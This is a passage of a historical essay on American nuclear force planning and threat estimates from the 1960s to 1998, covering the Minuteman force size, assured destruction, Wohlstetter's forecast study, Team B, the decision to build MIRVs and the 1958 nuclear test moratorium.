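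The planned number of Minuteman missiles rose to 1,300, fell to 1,200 in November 1963 and settled at 1,000 about a year later. An official comment published by the Office of the Historian, apparently from late 1963, noted that McNamara's numbers stayed much the same while his arguments for them changed. It suggested he might have judged the numbers to be "the minimum the Services will accept". A Pentagon adviser later explained the choice of 1,000 by saying it was a round number.

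### The greater-than-expected threat

McNamara combined several cautious assumptions in the calculations for his 1961 memorandum. He assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first, with little warning, while American forces were on normal peacetime alert, and he left out American nuclear forces based abroad. In the pessimistic case, he also assumed that the Soviet Union had the highest forecast number of missile sites, that many American weapons would be destroyed or fail, and that Soviet defences would stop many of the bombers.

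Multiplied together, these assumptions meant that about 1,500 of the 4,180 weapons the United States would have on alert in 1967 would reach their targets in the median case, and about 640 in the pessimistic one. A planner who wanted to be sure of delivering the median number even in the pessimistic case would have needed a force about 2.4 times as large.

Suppose each of four assumptions is cautious enough to have only a one in ten chance of being too optimistic. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four are too optimistic is one in 10,000. In practice they were linked, because a stronger Soviet attack would have made several things go wrong together. But McNamara himself called the full combination "relatively improbable".

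By 1965 the Pentagon was testing American forces against a threat greater than the intelligence agencies estimated. In his memorandum of that November, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, McNamara called this the "higher than expected" threat, later usually known as the greater-than-expected threat, and considered it unlikely. In the later 1960s its most worrying form was a Soviet force with accurate multiple warheads, which could destroy American missiles in their silos, and a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down those that survived.

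Such a threat could more than triple the number of missiles needed. For example, if 80 per cent of American missiles survive an attack, 80 per cent of those work and 90 per cent of those get through, the United States needs about 700 missiles to deliver 400 warheads, assuming one warhead each. If only 40 per cent survive and 50 per cent get through, it needs 2,500. This method set the force above the range of estimates, whereas the quantile formula would have set it at a high point within the range.

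McNamara responded to the greater-than-expected threat by improving the weapons rather than buying 2,500 missiles. He kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 and added decoys, a larger submarine missile called Poseidon and, eventually, multiple warheads. The number of warheads therefore grew more than the number of missiles, and a count of missiles alone would have missed much of the growth.

The Joint Chiefs cited a new Soviet defensive system near Tallinn, in Estonia, as evidence of hostile intent and a reason to build an American ABM system. According to the Office of the Historian, further intelligence showed that the Tallinn system was rather ineffective and posed no major threat to America's ability to retaliate.

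### Assured destruction

The Pentagon also tried to define how much nuclear force would be enough. Its standard, "assured destruction", was the ability to destroy a fixed share of Soviet society after absorbing a surprise attack. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith explained the standard in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which summarises the book, the United States had to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith wrote that the Secretary of Defense had made this judgement and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted it.

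Enthoven and Smith supported the judgement with a calculation of how much damage different numbers of warheads would do. It included only warheads that reached their targets, each of one megaton or the equivalent.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
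| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The first warheads would fall on the largest cities and later ones on smaller and smaller towns, so doubling the number from 400 to 800 would destroy only another 1 per cent of industry. This is why 400 megatons became the usual figure for "enough".

The table gives no clear reason to stop at 400 warheads, however. Industrial damage had nearly levelled off at 200, while deaths kept rising without a sharp bend. Each additional warhead would kill about 110,000 people between 200 and 400, and about 55,000 between 400 and 800. The figures also do not show how much destruction would deter a Soviet leader, so officials still had to decide how many warheads were enough.

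McNamara's Defense Department changed the level of destruction it considered sufficient several times. In November 1963 McNamara's goal was to be able to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Early in 1965 he told Congress that he wanted to be able to kill a quarter to a third of the population and destroy about two-thirds of industry. By 1968 the goal was 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. According to Enthoven and Smith's table, reducing the population target from 30 to 20 per cent would cut the number of delivered warheads needed from 400 to just under 200. But the planned numbers of Minuteman and Polaris missiles did not change.

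The standard fixed the share of Soviet society to be destroyed, so the United States did not have to match every Soviet missile. But the number of weapons it needed still depended on how many the Soviet Union could destroy or intercept. A pessimistic estimate of those Soviet capabilities could therefore raise the requirement.

### Did the limit restrain the force?

Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used the standard to argue for fewer missiles. His *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963) reproduced McNamara's estimates of the damage that American forces could do in mid-1969 with different numbers of Minuteman missiles. The goal at the time was to destroy 30 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry.

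| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, the United States could meet the goal with its submarines, bombers and other ICBMs, without any Minuteman missiles. The Minuteman missiles were needed only in the pessimistic case, in which 1,000 of them would just meet the goal. McNamara was asking for 1,200 when he produced these figures, so they probably don't explain why he chose 1,000.

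Gordon wanted to delay some of the 1,200 planned missiles and save $571 million in the next budget, but he did not ask Johnson to abandon the plan. He listed the objections he expected, including that Congress and the public might not accept a budget that, for the first time, did not add to strategic forces. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, Carl Kaysen, a senior White House aide, also seemed to believe that 950 missiles could do almost the same job as 1,200, but he did not press for a cut.

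There is better evidence that the standard helped McNamara refuse further increases. The Minuteman force stopped at 1,000, less than half of what the Air Force had requested for 1967. Figures attached to Smith's memorandum show funding for strategic offensive forces falling from $9.1 billion in fiscal 1962 to a planned $5.3 billion in fiscal 1965. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because the government paid for a missile once and then kept it for years. But McNamara would have found it harder to resist the services' requests without an argument for stopping.

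Robert McNamara did not use the assured-destruction standard to reduce the Minuteman and Polaris programmes once they exceeded it. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records his view that American offensive forces were "far more than adequate" for assured destruction, even after a surprise attack. The standard restrained requests for more missiles but justified most of those the government had already chosen.

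### McNamara's explanation in 1967

McNamara explained the build-up in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and American officials could not be certain that it would not. With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". He insisted that what officials knew at the time had justified the decision.

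This explanation is stronger than it might seem, because satellite photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had but not what it planned. In 1961 the United States had to order weapons that it would not have until the middle of the decade. Gordon's table also partly supports McNamara, because the argument for Minuteman depended on the difference between the expected and pessimistic cases. But part of that difference came from doubts about whether American weapons would work, which better intelligence about the Soviet Union would not have removed.

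McNamara's 1961 memorandum is harder to reconcile with the speech. In it he told Kennedy that if the Soviet Union built far more missiles than expected, "we are confident that we will find out about it in time" to respond. He was already expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and expected to deploy new missiles about 26 months after ordering them. The United States could therefore have kept the factories ready and waited for evidence of a large Soviet build-up. McKenna had first proposed something similar for Britain's four extra battleships in 1909.

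Waiting would have carried some risk, because American intelligence might have been slow to detect a Soviet build-up. It did later underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the late 1960s. But Kennedy's advisers knew about this uncertainty in November 1961, and most of them still thought McNamara's force was larger than the country needed.

Critics have therefore put more weight on politics. In 1968 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books treated the build-up after the missile gap as a victory of politics over reason. The Cato Institute (2013) argues more generally that American nuclear policy rested on myths invented partly "to manage Pentagon politics". But politics alone does not explain why McNamara refused more than half of the Air Force's request, and the records of 1961 and 1963 contain real calculations about survival and damage. Uncertainty gave him a reason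 to prepare for a larger Soviet force, but pressure from the services and Congress better explains why he built missiles in advance instead of relying on spare production capacity.

McNamara's 1967 speech showed how hard it was to limit the build-up. He said that the American lead in warheads was greater than the government had planned and more than the country needed. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American ABM system would give the Soviet Union a strong reason to add enough missiles to overcome it, and he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". But he also announced a limited ABM system, costing about $5 billion, to defend against a possible Chinese attack.

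McNamara admitted that the American build-up of 1961 must have affected Soviet plans. Kennedy's advisers had raised that possibility in November 1961 but found it too difficult to analyse "with any confidence". They suggested that the administration could emphasise in its next budget that the build-up was slowing, although the number of American missiles was still going to rise for several years.

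## Multiple warheads, Team B and the dispute over underestimation, 1969–1998

By the early 1970s many American critics of the Pentagon believed that it always exaggerated Soviet strength, and the bomber and missile gaps had given them reason to. Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1959 that a Soviet first strike could cripple the American bomber force, tested this belief against the forecasts officials made after the missile gap and found that most of them were too low.

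### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, used the annual posture statements in which the Secretary of Defense explained his programmes to Congress. He preferred them to National Intelligence Estimates because they gave precise numbers and because the Secretary used them to argue for spending. The Secretary had also said that his high figures exceeded the highest in those estimates. Wohlstetter searched the statements for every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that essentially covered launchers already under construction.

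He found 51 forecasts. The Soviet Union deployed more than the midpoint in 49 cases, and more than the high figure in 42.

| Soviet force | Forecasts | Cases above the high figure | Average midpoint, as a share of the actual force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 9 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 12 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 12 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 9 | 77% |

Comparing whole forces makes forecasts look more accurate than they were, because missiles that already existed at the time of the forecast count in both the predicted and actual totals. When Wohlstetter counted only launchers the Soviet Union began building after the forecast, the number of new ICBMs was on average three times the forecast midpoint.

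Garthoff describes the same error in the intelligence estimates. In October 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970. The Air Force dissented and expected 600 to 900. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. This counts against the bureaucratic explanation, since the Air Force had the most to gain from a high figure and its estimate was also far too low.

The 51 forecasts were not independent, however. Many covered the same missiles, and both Wohlstetter and Garthoff trace much of the error to the assumption that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap had also encouraged low forecasts. But officials kept making the same mistake for years while their information improved, which is hard to excuse as bad luck.

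Wohlstetter's sample also begins just after the largest overestimates. He did not claim that officials always guessed low, and he pointed out that even the missile gap had involved errors in both directions. According to Garthoff, the agencies expected in early 1960 that the Soviet Union would build 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and it eventually built 709. American analysts paid less attention to these missiles, which threatened Europe and Asia, than to those that could reach the United States.

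### The replies to Wohlstetter

In a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter argued that even an overestimate need not cause a build-up. McNamara had rejected a heavy missile defence because he expected Soviet missiles to overwhelm it, so expecting a larger threat had led him to do less. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States had spent heavily on air defences partly because its experts underestimated how soon it would face ICBMs.

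*Foreign Policy* printed three replies to the first article. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone complained that Wohlstetter was attacking a claim nobody had made. He had quoted an unnamed writer as saying that the United States "invariably" set the pace of the arms race, but the closest sentence they could find, in a book by Herbert York, did not contain that word.

Their stronger objection was that Wohlstetter had counted only launchers and bombers. They wrote that in the same years American officials had overestimated Soviet missile defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the speed of Chinese missile development. McNamara said in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile or space rocket before the end of the year, and he used the prospect of Chinese ICBMs to justify an American missile defence. By 1974 the Pentagon forecast only 20 to 30 Chinese ICBMs by the end of the decade.

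A writer in The New York Review of Books went further and claimed that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the estimated worst case. That claim is wrong for launchers and bombers in the 1960s, but more convincing for missile defences and the quality of Soviet weapons.

The columnist Joseph Alsop thought it didn't matter whether the forecasts were accurate. He recalled that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a missile gap in October 1960, and he compared Eisenhower's inaction to taking a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. This is extreme worst-case planning. The share of analysts who feared a gap was not the probability that one existed, and a Soviet lead in missiles would not by itself have destroyed the United States.

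These disputes have continued. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) built on Wohlstetter's work to challenge the claim that American weapons programmes are unnecessary and provoke rivals to respond.

### The Tallinn system and the decision to build MIRVs

The overestimate of Soviet missile defences shaped American forces more than the underestimate of Soviet missiles did. The Soviet system near Tallinn that had worried the Joint Chiefs used a new air-defence missile, the SA-5, which could reach very high altitudes. American bomber crews now planned to attack at low altitude, so some American analysts, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, concluded that the system must be meant to stop missiles.

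Garthoff explains that they had considered the system only as a defense against American bombers based in the United States, while the Soviet Union also had to consider other aircraft in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Still, the suspicion had some basis. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in his reply to Wohlstetter that the Soviet Union had tested an earlier system, called Griffon, against both aircraft and missile warheads, and had shown the tests on television.

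Nitze remembered one forecast of 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones that analysts could identify as missile defences.

The United States prepared for the larger defence by developing MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on one missile and each aimed at its own target. A defence with 1,000 interceptors that each stop one warhead can stop 1,000 single-warhead missiles, but only 333 missiles with three warheads each. In 1967 McNamara told Congress that the United States had to plan for a Soviet missile defence around major cities by the early 1970s. He repeated this in 1968. Halperin and Stone say that within a year almost all intelligence analysts agreed that the Tallinn system could not intercept missiles.

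The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 anyway. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited both countries' defences, and a 1974 protocol reduced each side to one site with 100 launchers. These limits largely removed the original reason for MIRVs, but the American programme continued.

Nitze thought the forecast was wrong partly because the American response worked. In his account, the Soviet Union abandoned a large missile defence after deciding it would not stop MIRVs. If so, the United States gained something from preparing for a defence that never appeared. His argument is a weaker justification for continuing with MIRVs after 1972, when a treaty already restricted the Soviet system. But MIRVs could still insure against Soviet cheating, and they let the armed services cover more targets without buying more missiles.

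### Why the United States did not ban MIRVs

The first Soviet missiles with MIRVs became operational in 1975, five years after the first American ones. American officials had expected a shorter lead. In 1970 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, told Congress that the Soviet Union could have MIRVs as early as mid-1971 if it pursued an ambitious programme.

The intelligence agencies were already under pressure over this question. In 1969 they drafted a finding that a new multiple-warhead version of the large Soviet SS-9 missile did not have MIRVs, although Laird had recently said in public that it did. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the CIA director, Richard Helms, to "clarify" the draft. Garthoff reports that Helms's staff changed the wording but kept the finding.

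A few months later Laird objected to a passage saying that the Soviet Union could not expect to attack the United States without unacceptable retaliation. Helms removed it, and the State Department restored it as a dissent. Laird's public claim about the SS-9 fits the definition of threat inflation because it went beyond what the intelligence agencies believed the evidence supported.

The two countries were then holding the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union had long refused to allow. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up with the United States, where MIRV flight tests had begun in 1968. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Garthoff,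 who took part in the talks, writes that the United States had made clear it would accept no limit on them.

Verification was difficult, but probably not the decisive problem. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Flight tests were easier to watch, and American radar stations around the Soviet Union already monitored them. In the SS-9 dispute, analysts disagreed for a time about what the tests meant, but a ban on testing any missile with more than one warhead would have avoided much of that ambiguity. The SALT II agreement of 1979 counted a missile as carrying MIRVs if its type had been tested with them.

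A ban on testing MIRVs would have treated both countries alike before the first American tests, but by 1970 it would have preserved an American advantage that the Soviet Union had no reason to accept. A fair agreement would then have required the United States to give up weapons it had nearly finished developing, and American officials found their lead too useful for that. They defended the 1972 agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, by pointing to the American lead in warheads. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

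### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s gave critics of the CIA a strong argument just as the Soviet missile force was catching up. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked for a group of sceptics to examine the same secret information as the official estimators and write a competing report. The CIA director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

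There were three panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The last became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members and advisers included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the intelligence estimates suggested. Nobody appointed a panel to consider whether Soviet aims were less ambitious and threatening than estimated.

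Team B argued that CIA analysts relied too much on technical data, such as photographs and missile tests, and too little on Soviet doctrine and political writings. It accused them of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and so regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, and that they wanted the greatest superiority they could get. It warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983.

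The criticism of mirror-imaging had merit, because the belief that Soviet leaders would be content with a few hundred missiles had produced forecasts less than half the true figure. But correcting that assumption about Soviet aims did not show how many weapons Soviet factories would build. Garthoff later compared Team B's predictions on that subject with what happened, and they were poor.

| Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
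|---|---|
| About 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| Criticised the CIA for expecting few SS-16 mobile ICBMs | None deployed |
| Feared the conversion of SS-20 intermediate-range missiles into ICBMs | None converted |
| Expected a mobile Soviet missile defence | None deployed |
| Saw no sign that civilian needs would slow the military build-up | Growth in military spending had just slowed, and stayed slow for years |

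Garthoff found that whenever Team B corrected the CIA on a specific point, it made the danger greater, a one-sided pattern that Kaufmann lists as a mark of threat inflation. Team B also found it worrying that American intelligence had no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, much as Strategic Air Command officers had refused to be reassured by photographs that showed no missile sites. Some of Team B's other forecasts, such as the number of Backfire bombers, may have been honest errors.

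Team B's defenders point out that its main subject was Soviet strategy. Pipes said in 2003 that later evidence had completely proved that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's. The evidence supports him on military doctrine, since Soviet officers did plan to take the offensive and gain every advantage if war came. The political scientist Richard Betts has distinguished this from the question of whether Soviet political leaders wanted a war or expected to profit from one. The evidence on that question points much more towards caution.

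The defenders also had some support on missile accuracy, which the intelligence agencies had tended to underestimate in the early 1970s. Tests of two Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, in late 1977 and early 1978 gave better results than expected, and the official estimates moved closer to Team B's. By 1983, however, analysts had concluded that these estimates were too high.

### From launchers to warheads, throw-weight and spending

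The Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969, and in all strategic missile launchers and bombers combined in 1973. Team B and others called the build-up unprecedented. Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union added 1,050 launchers and bombers between 1968 and 1972, while the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 because it could gain more from MIRVs. It had 9,200 strategic warheads in 1980, against 6,000 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union came closest to equality in 1990, with 10,700 warheads against 12,700 American ones.

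Americans who thought the Soviet Union was ahead could point instead to throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. Soviet missiles were generally much larger, so the Soviet Union led easily on this measure. This lead mattered because a larger missile could carry more or heavier warheads, and the Soviet Union might later use that capacity. But throw-weight left out bombers and was a poor guide to whether a warhead would hit its target.

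No single number showed which side was stronger. Wohlstetter calculated that the United States had about 50 percent more offensive warheads in 1972 than around 1960. The area those weapons could destroy had roughly halved, however, because the average warhead had become much smaller. His figures end just as the United States was starting to deploy MIRVs, so they leave out most of the later growth in warheads.

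Spending was another measure. Wohlstetter found that American spending on strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, had fallen from over $19 billion in its peak years before 1962 to $6.77 billion in 1974. Meanwhile, the CIA estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations warned of a "spending gap". In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 per cent, and that weapons purchases had barely grown. According to Garthoff, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger stopped mentioning the subject.

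### The window of vulnerability

MIRVs made it practical to attack an opponent's missiles in their silos. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American ICBM silos would take 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union had 1,601 ICBMs in the mid-1970s, too few if each carried one warhead, but 211 SS-18s with ten warheads each would have been enough. Soviet planners could destroy several American missiles for each one they used, which gave both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

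The danger depended heavily on accuracy. A common approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²),

where r is the distance within which the warhead would destroy the silo and c is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Suppose r is 1.5 times c. Each warhead then has a 79 per cent chance of success, and an attack with two warheads per silo leaves about 44 of 1,000 silos intact. If the typical miss is a third larger than analysts thought, about 173 survive, nearly four times as many. Both figures assume that every warhead arrives and that the two do not interfere with each other.

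In 1973 the intelligence agencies expected the Minuteman force to be in serious danger by 1982. After the Soviet tests of 1977 and 1978, they changed the date to 1980 or 1981. Politicians and commentators began to speak of a "window of vulnerability", a period when the Soviet Union could destroy most American ICBMs, lasting until the United States fixed the problem. Ronald Reagan used the idea in his 1980 presidential campaign.

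The United States would have kept most of its warheads even if it had lost every ICBM. The silos held about 2,150 of the 9,200, while submarines and bombers carried the other 7,000 or so. The Soviet Union could have destroyed some of those as well, but submarines at sea were very hard to find. An American president could still have destroyed Soviet cities. Those who worried about the window of vulnerability replied that he might not dare to, because the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities with missiles it had kept in reserve.

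The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, tried to include in the 1979 and 1980 estimates an analysis of what American and Soviet forces could do in a war. This made Soviet capabilities look less impressive. Garthoff reports that the heads of military intelligence objected that only the Pentagon should compare American and foreign forces. The 1980 estimate ended up with two complete sets of main conclusions, one from Turner and one from the military intelligence heads.

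Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to decide what to do about the MX, a new American ICBM with ten warheads. The government had failed to find a way to base it that was both safe from attack and politically acceptable. In April 1983 the Scowcroft Commission concluded that the vulnerability of the silos mattered less than people had feared, because the United States had submarines and bombers in case one part of its force failed. The intelligence agencies had made the same point ten years earlier.

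The commission reached this conclusion while still using the alarming estimate of Soviet accuracy, but it had changed the measure from the survival of ICBMs to the survival of the whole force. Even so, it proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be vulnerable, and developing a small single-warhead missile that would be a less tempting target. Soon afterwards the agencies lowered their estimates of Soviet accuracy and predicted that Minuteman would not be in danger until the early 1990s.

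### The Rumsfeld Commission

After the Cold War the United States faced no rival with comparable forces, but forecasts of what a country could build remained important in the debate over missile defence. Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Secretary of Defense during the Team B exercise, led a commission on foreign missile threats that reported in July 1998. It concluded that several emerging missile states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The five years ran from a government's decision to build such a missile, and the commission warned that the United States might not know about that decision for some time, so the forecast had no fixed date on which anyone could declare it wrong.

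Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The last stage failed, but the attempt surprised American analysts and seemed to support the commission. In 1999 Congress made a national missile defence official policy, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The intelligence agencies' own 1999 estimate gave both likely and possible outcomes, but put the possible ones first. It said that in the second half of the following decade Iran could use Russian technology and help to test an ICBM able to reach many parts of the United States. Iran put a small satellite into orbit in 2009, which required some of the same technology, but it had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2010.

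If North Korea had already decided to build an ICBM when the Rumsfeld Commission reported in 1998, the commission's five-year estimate ran out in 2003, and North Korea had not deployed one by then. A longer-range rocket failed less than a minute after launch in 2006, and North Korea first tested an ICBM successfully in July 2017.

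## Cases in which the leading state held back, 1958–1991

The United States sometimes responded to a lead by limiting its own weapons programs. It stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from 1958, and in 1963 it gave up testing them in the atmosphere. It abandoned biological weapons in 1969, and in 1991 it withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons. The debate over testing is the clearest case for judging how much a lead matters, because officials on both sides agreed that the United States was ahead.

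### The argument over a test halt in 1958

In March 1958 a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe assessed what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if nuclear testing stopped. In its *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, printed in the State Department series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the panel expected the United States to have tested warheads of every weight from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of the year, and to lead in nearly all weight classes. If both countries kept testing after that, the panel expected Soviet designs to improve faster because they started further behind, and both countries to approach the same practical limits.

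The leader had a reason to stop testing, because continued testing by both sides would shrink its lead. Suppose the best possible warhead scores 100, American designs score 90 and Soviet designs 60, and each year of testing closes a fifth of each country's remaining distance to 100. After five years the scores would be about 97 and 87, and the American lead would have fallen from 30 points to 10. If both countries stopped testing and espionage closed only a twentieth of the gap between them each year, the lead after five years would still be about 23 points.

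President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee accepted this reasoning. It met in Puerto Rico in April and concluded that a halt would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained", according to a declassified history published by the advocacy group ICAAD. In August the office of James Killian, the president's science adviser, went further, arguing in a paper attached to the *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* that more tests might reduce America's relative strength and that an earlier halt would have preserved a larger lead.

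Members of Bethe's panel could not agree whether a halt would be a net military advantage, and the panel did not recommend one. The State Department's later *Summary of Print Volume III* nevertheless describes the panel as supporting a suspension. The panel also thought the Soviet Union would probably soon have warheads for most of its major military needs, so a lead in warhead design might not be worth much.

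In a paper circulated with the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958), Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, accepted the estimates of the American lead and agreed that continued testing would narrow it. But he denied that warhead technology was "an adequate index of relative military posture". The Soviet Union could make up for a weaker warhead with a larger missile, better accuracy or greater numbers. The United States needed compact warheads for submarines and for missile defence.

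The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the comparison with the Soviet Union almost entirely. Their chairman, General Nathan Twining, wrote on 30 April that earlier discussions might have given "undue emphasis" to parity or supremacy (Twining (1958), *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*). The chiefs wanted a "complete spectrum of weapons" that could meet any threat. They had replaced the restraint rule's margin over the rival with an absolute requirement, which no lead over the Soviet Union could satisfy. In the example above, five more years of testing would reduce the US lead by 20 points but raise the US score by seven, and the chiefs cared about the seven-point gain.

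Other opponents worried about cheating. Edward Teller argued that the United States had to keep testing because it could not reliably detect small or underground Soviet explosions, according to Time's *The Atom*. He and the Atomic Energy Commission also wanted "clean" weapons, which would produce less radioactive fallout. But Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had conceded in January that even if testing stopped that September, the United States could stockpile warheads for its long- and intermediate-range missiles, according to minutes published by ICAAD.

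Killian, Strauss and Quarles met on 26 April 1958. A record enclosed with the *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958) shows that all three expected the United States to be ahead in warheads after that summer's tests. Killian wanted to stop testing then, but Strauss and Quarles did not, because they disagreed with him about the purpose of the lead.

The same meeting also discussed a ban on missile tests, but Killian's advice on this was different. His studies suggested that the Soviet Union was well ahead in ballistic missiles, and that a ban might leave it with a working missile force while the United States had none. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles therefore decided not to pursue the idea. Killian's committee also hoped that an early offer on nuclear tests would make it harder for the Soviet Union to demand a halt to missile tests as well. This contrast is good evidence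 that being ahead made American officials more willing to consider a limit, though Killian's advice also fits the simpler rule of proposing limits only where they hurt the rival more.

### Why Eisenhower stopped testing

According to the notes to Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Eisenhower told Strauss in August 1956 that the country could accept a test ban because the physicist I. I. Rabi had informed him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. Eisenhower did not suspend testing for another two years.

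Diplomatic pressure on the United States increased when the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing from 31 March 1958. In his reply to Khrushchev, Eisenhower pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity" (Office of the Historian). Fallout had also alarmed people in many countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, by the National Security Archive's count. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers thought most of the arguments against testing were exaggerated, but in May they unanimously urged the commission to accept limits that would sharply reduce fallout (General Advisory Committee, 1958).

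Dulles told Eisenhower in a State Department memorandum (1958) that Killian had made a "persuasive case" about the relative effect of more tests. But he based his recommendation on his view that the political losses from testing outweighed the slight military gains. In August he told colleagues that Japan, India and the governments likely to take power in Britain and West Germany would turn away from a country that refused to stop testing. He thought isolation was more dangerous than a massive nuclear attack "so long as we retain our retaliatory power", according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Quarles still believed that a halt would hurt the United States militarily, but he accepted that the technical talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva had made it hard to refuse one.

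On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same and negotiations began. He had already suggested letting the Atomic Energy Commission add any tests it really needed to that year's programme (Greene, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, 1958). The commission and the Defense Department then chose extra shots they could fire before the deadline, as the commission's new chairman, John McCone, explained in a letter to Eisenhower (1958). The United States tested 77 times that year, more than twice as often as in any earlier year. Like the Soviet Union in March, it stopped just after finishing a large series.

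### The moratorium and the Soviet resumption

The last American tests before the moratorium made a permanent ban harder to negotiate. The experts at Geneva had designed a monitoring network that was supposed to identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. According to the State Department's summary, the new data showed that the network could do this with the same confidence only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Killian reported in the spring of 1959 that deliberate concealment could reduce an underground explosion's signal by a factor of ten or more (Killian, *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*).

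Eisenhower extended the suspension of nuclear testing by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. It did not resume, and neither did the Soviet Union or Britain. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

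On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that he had passed Khrushchev a note warning that new tests would only help the United States. Killian had likewise told American leaders that testing favoured the Soviet Union.

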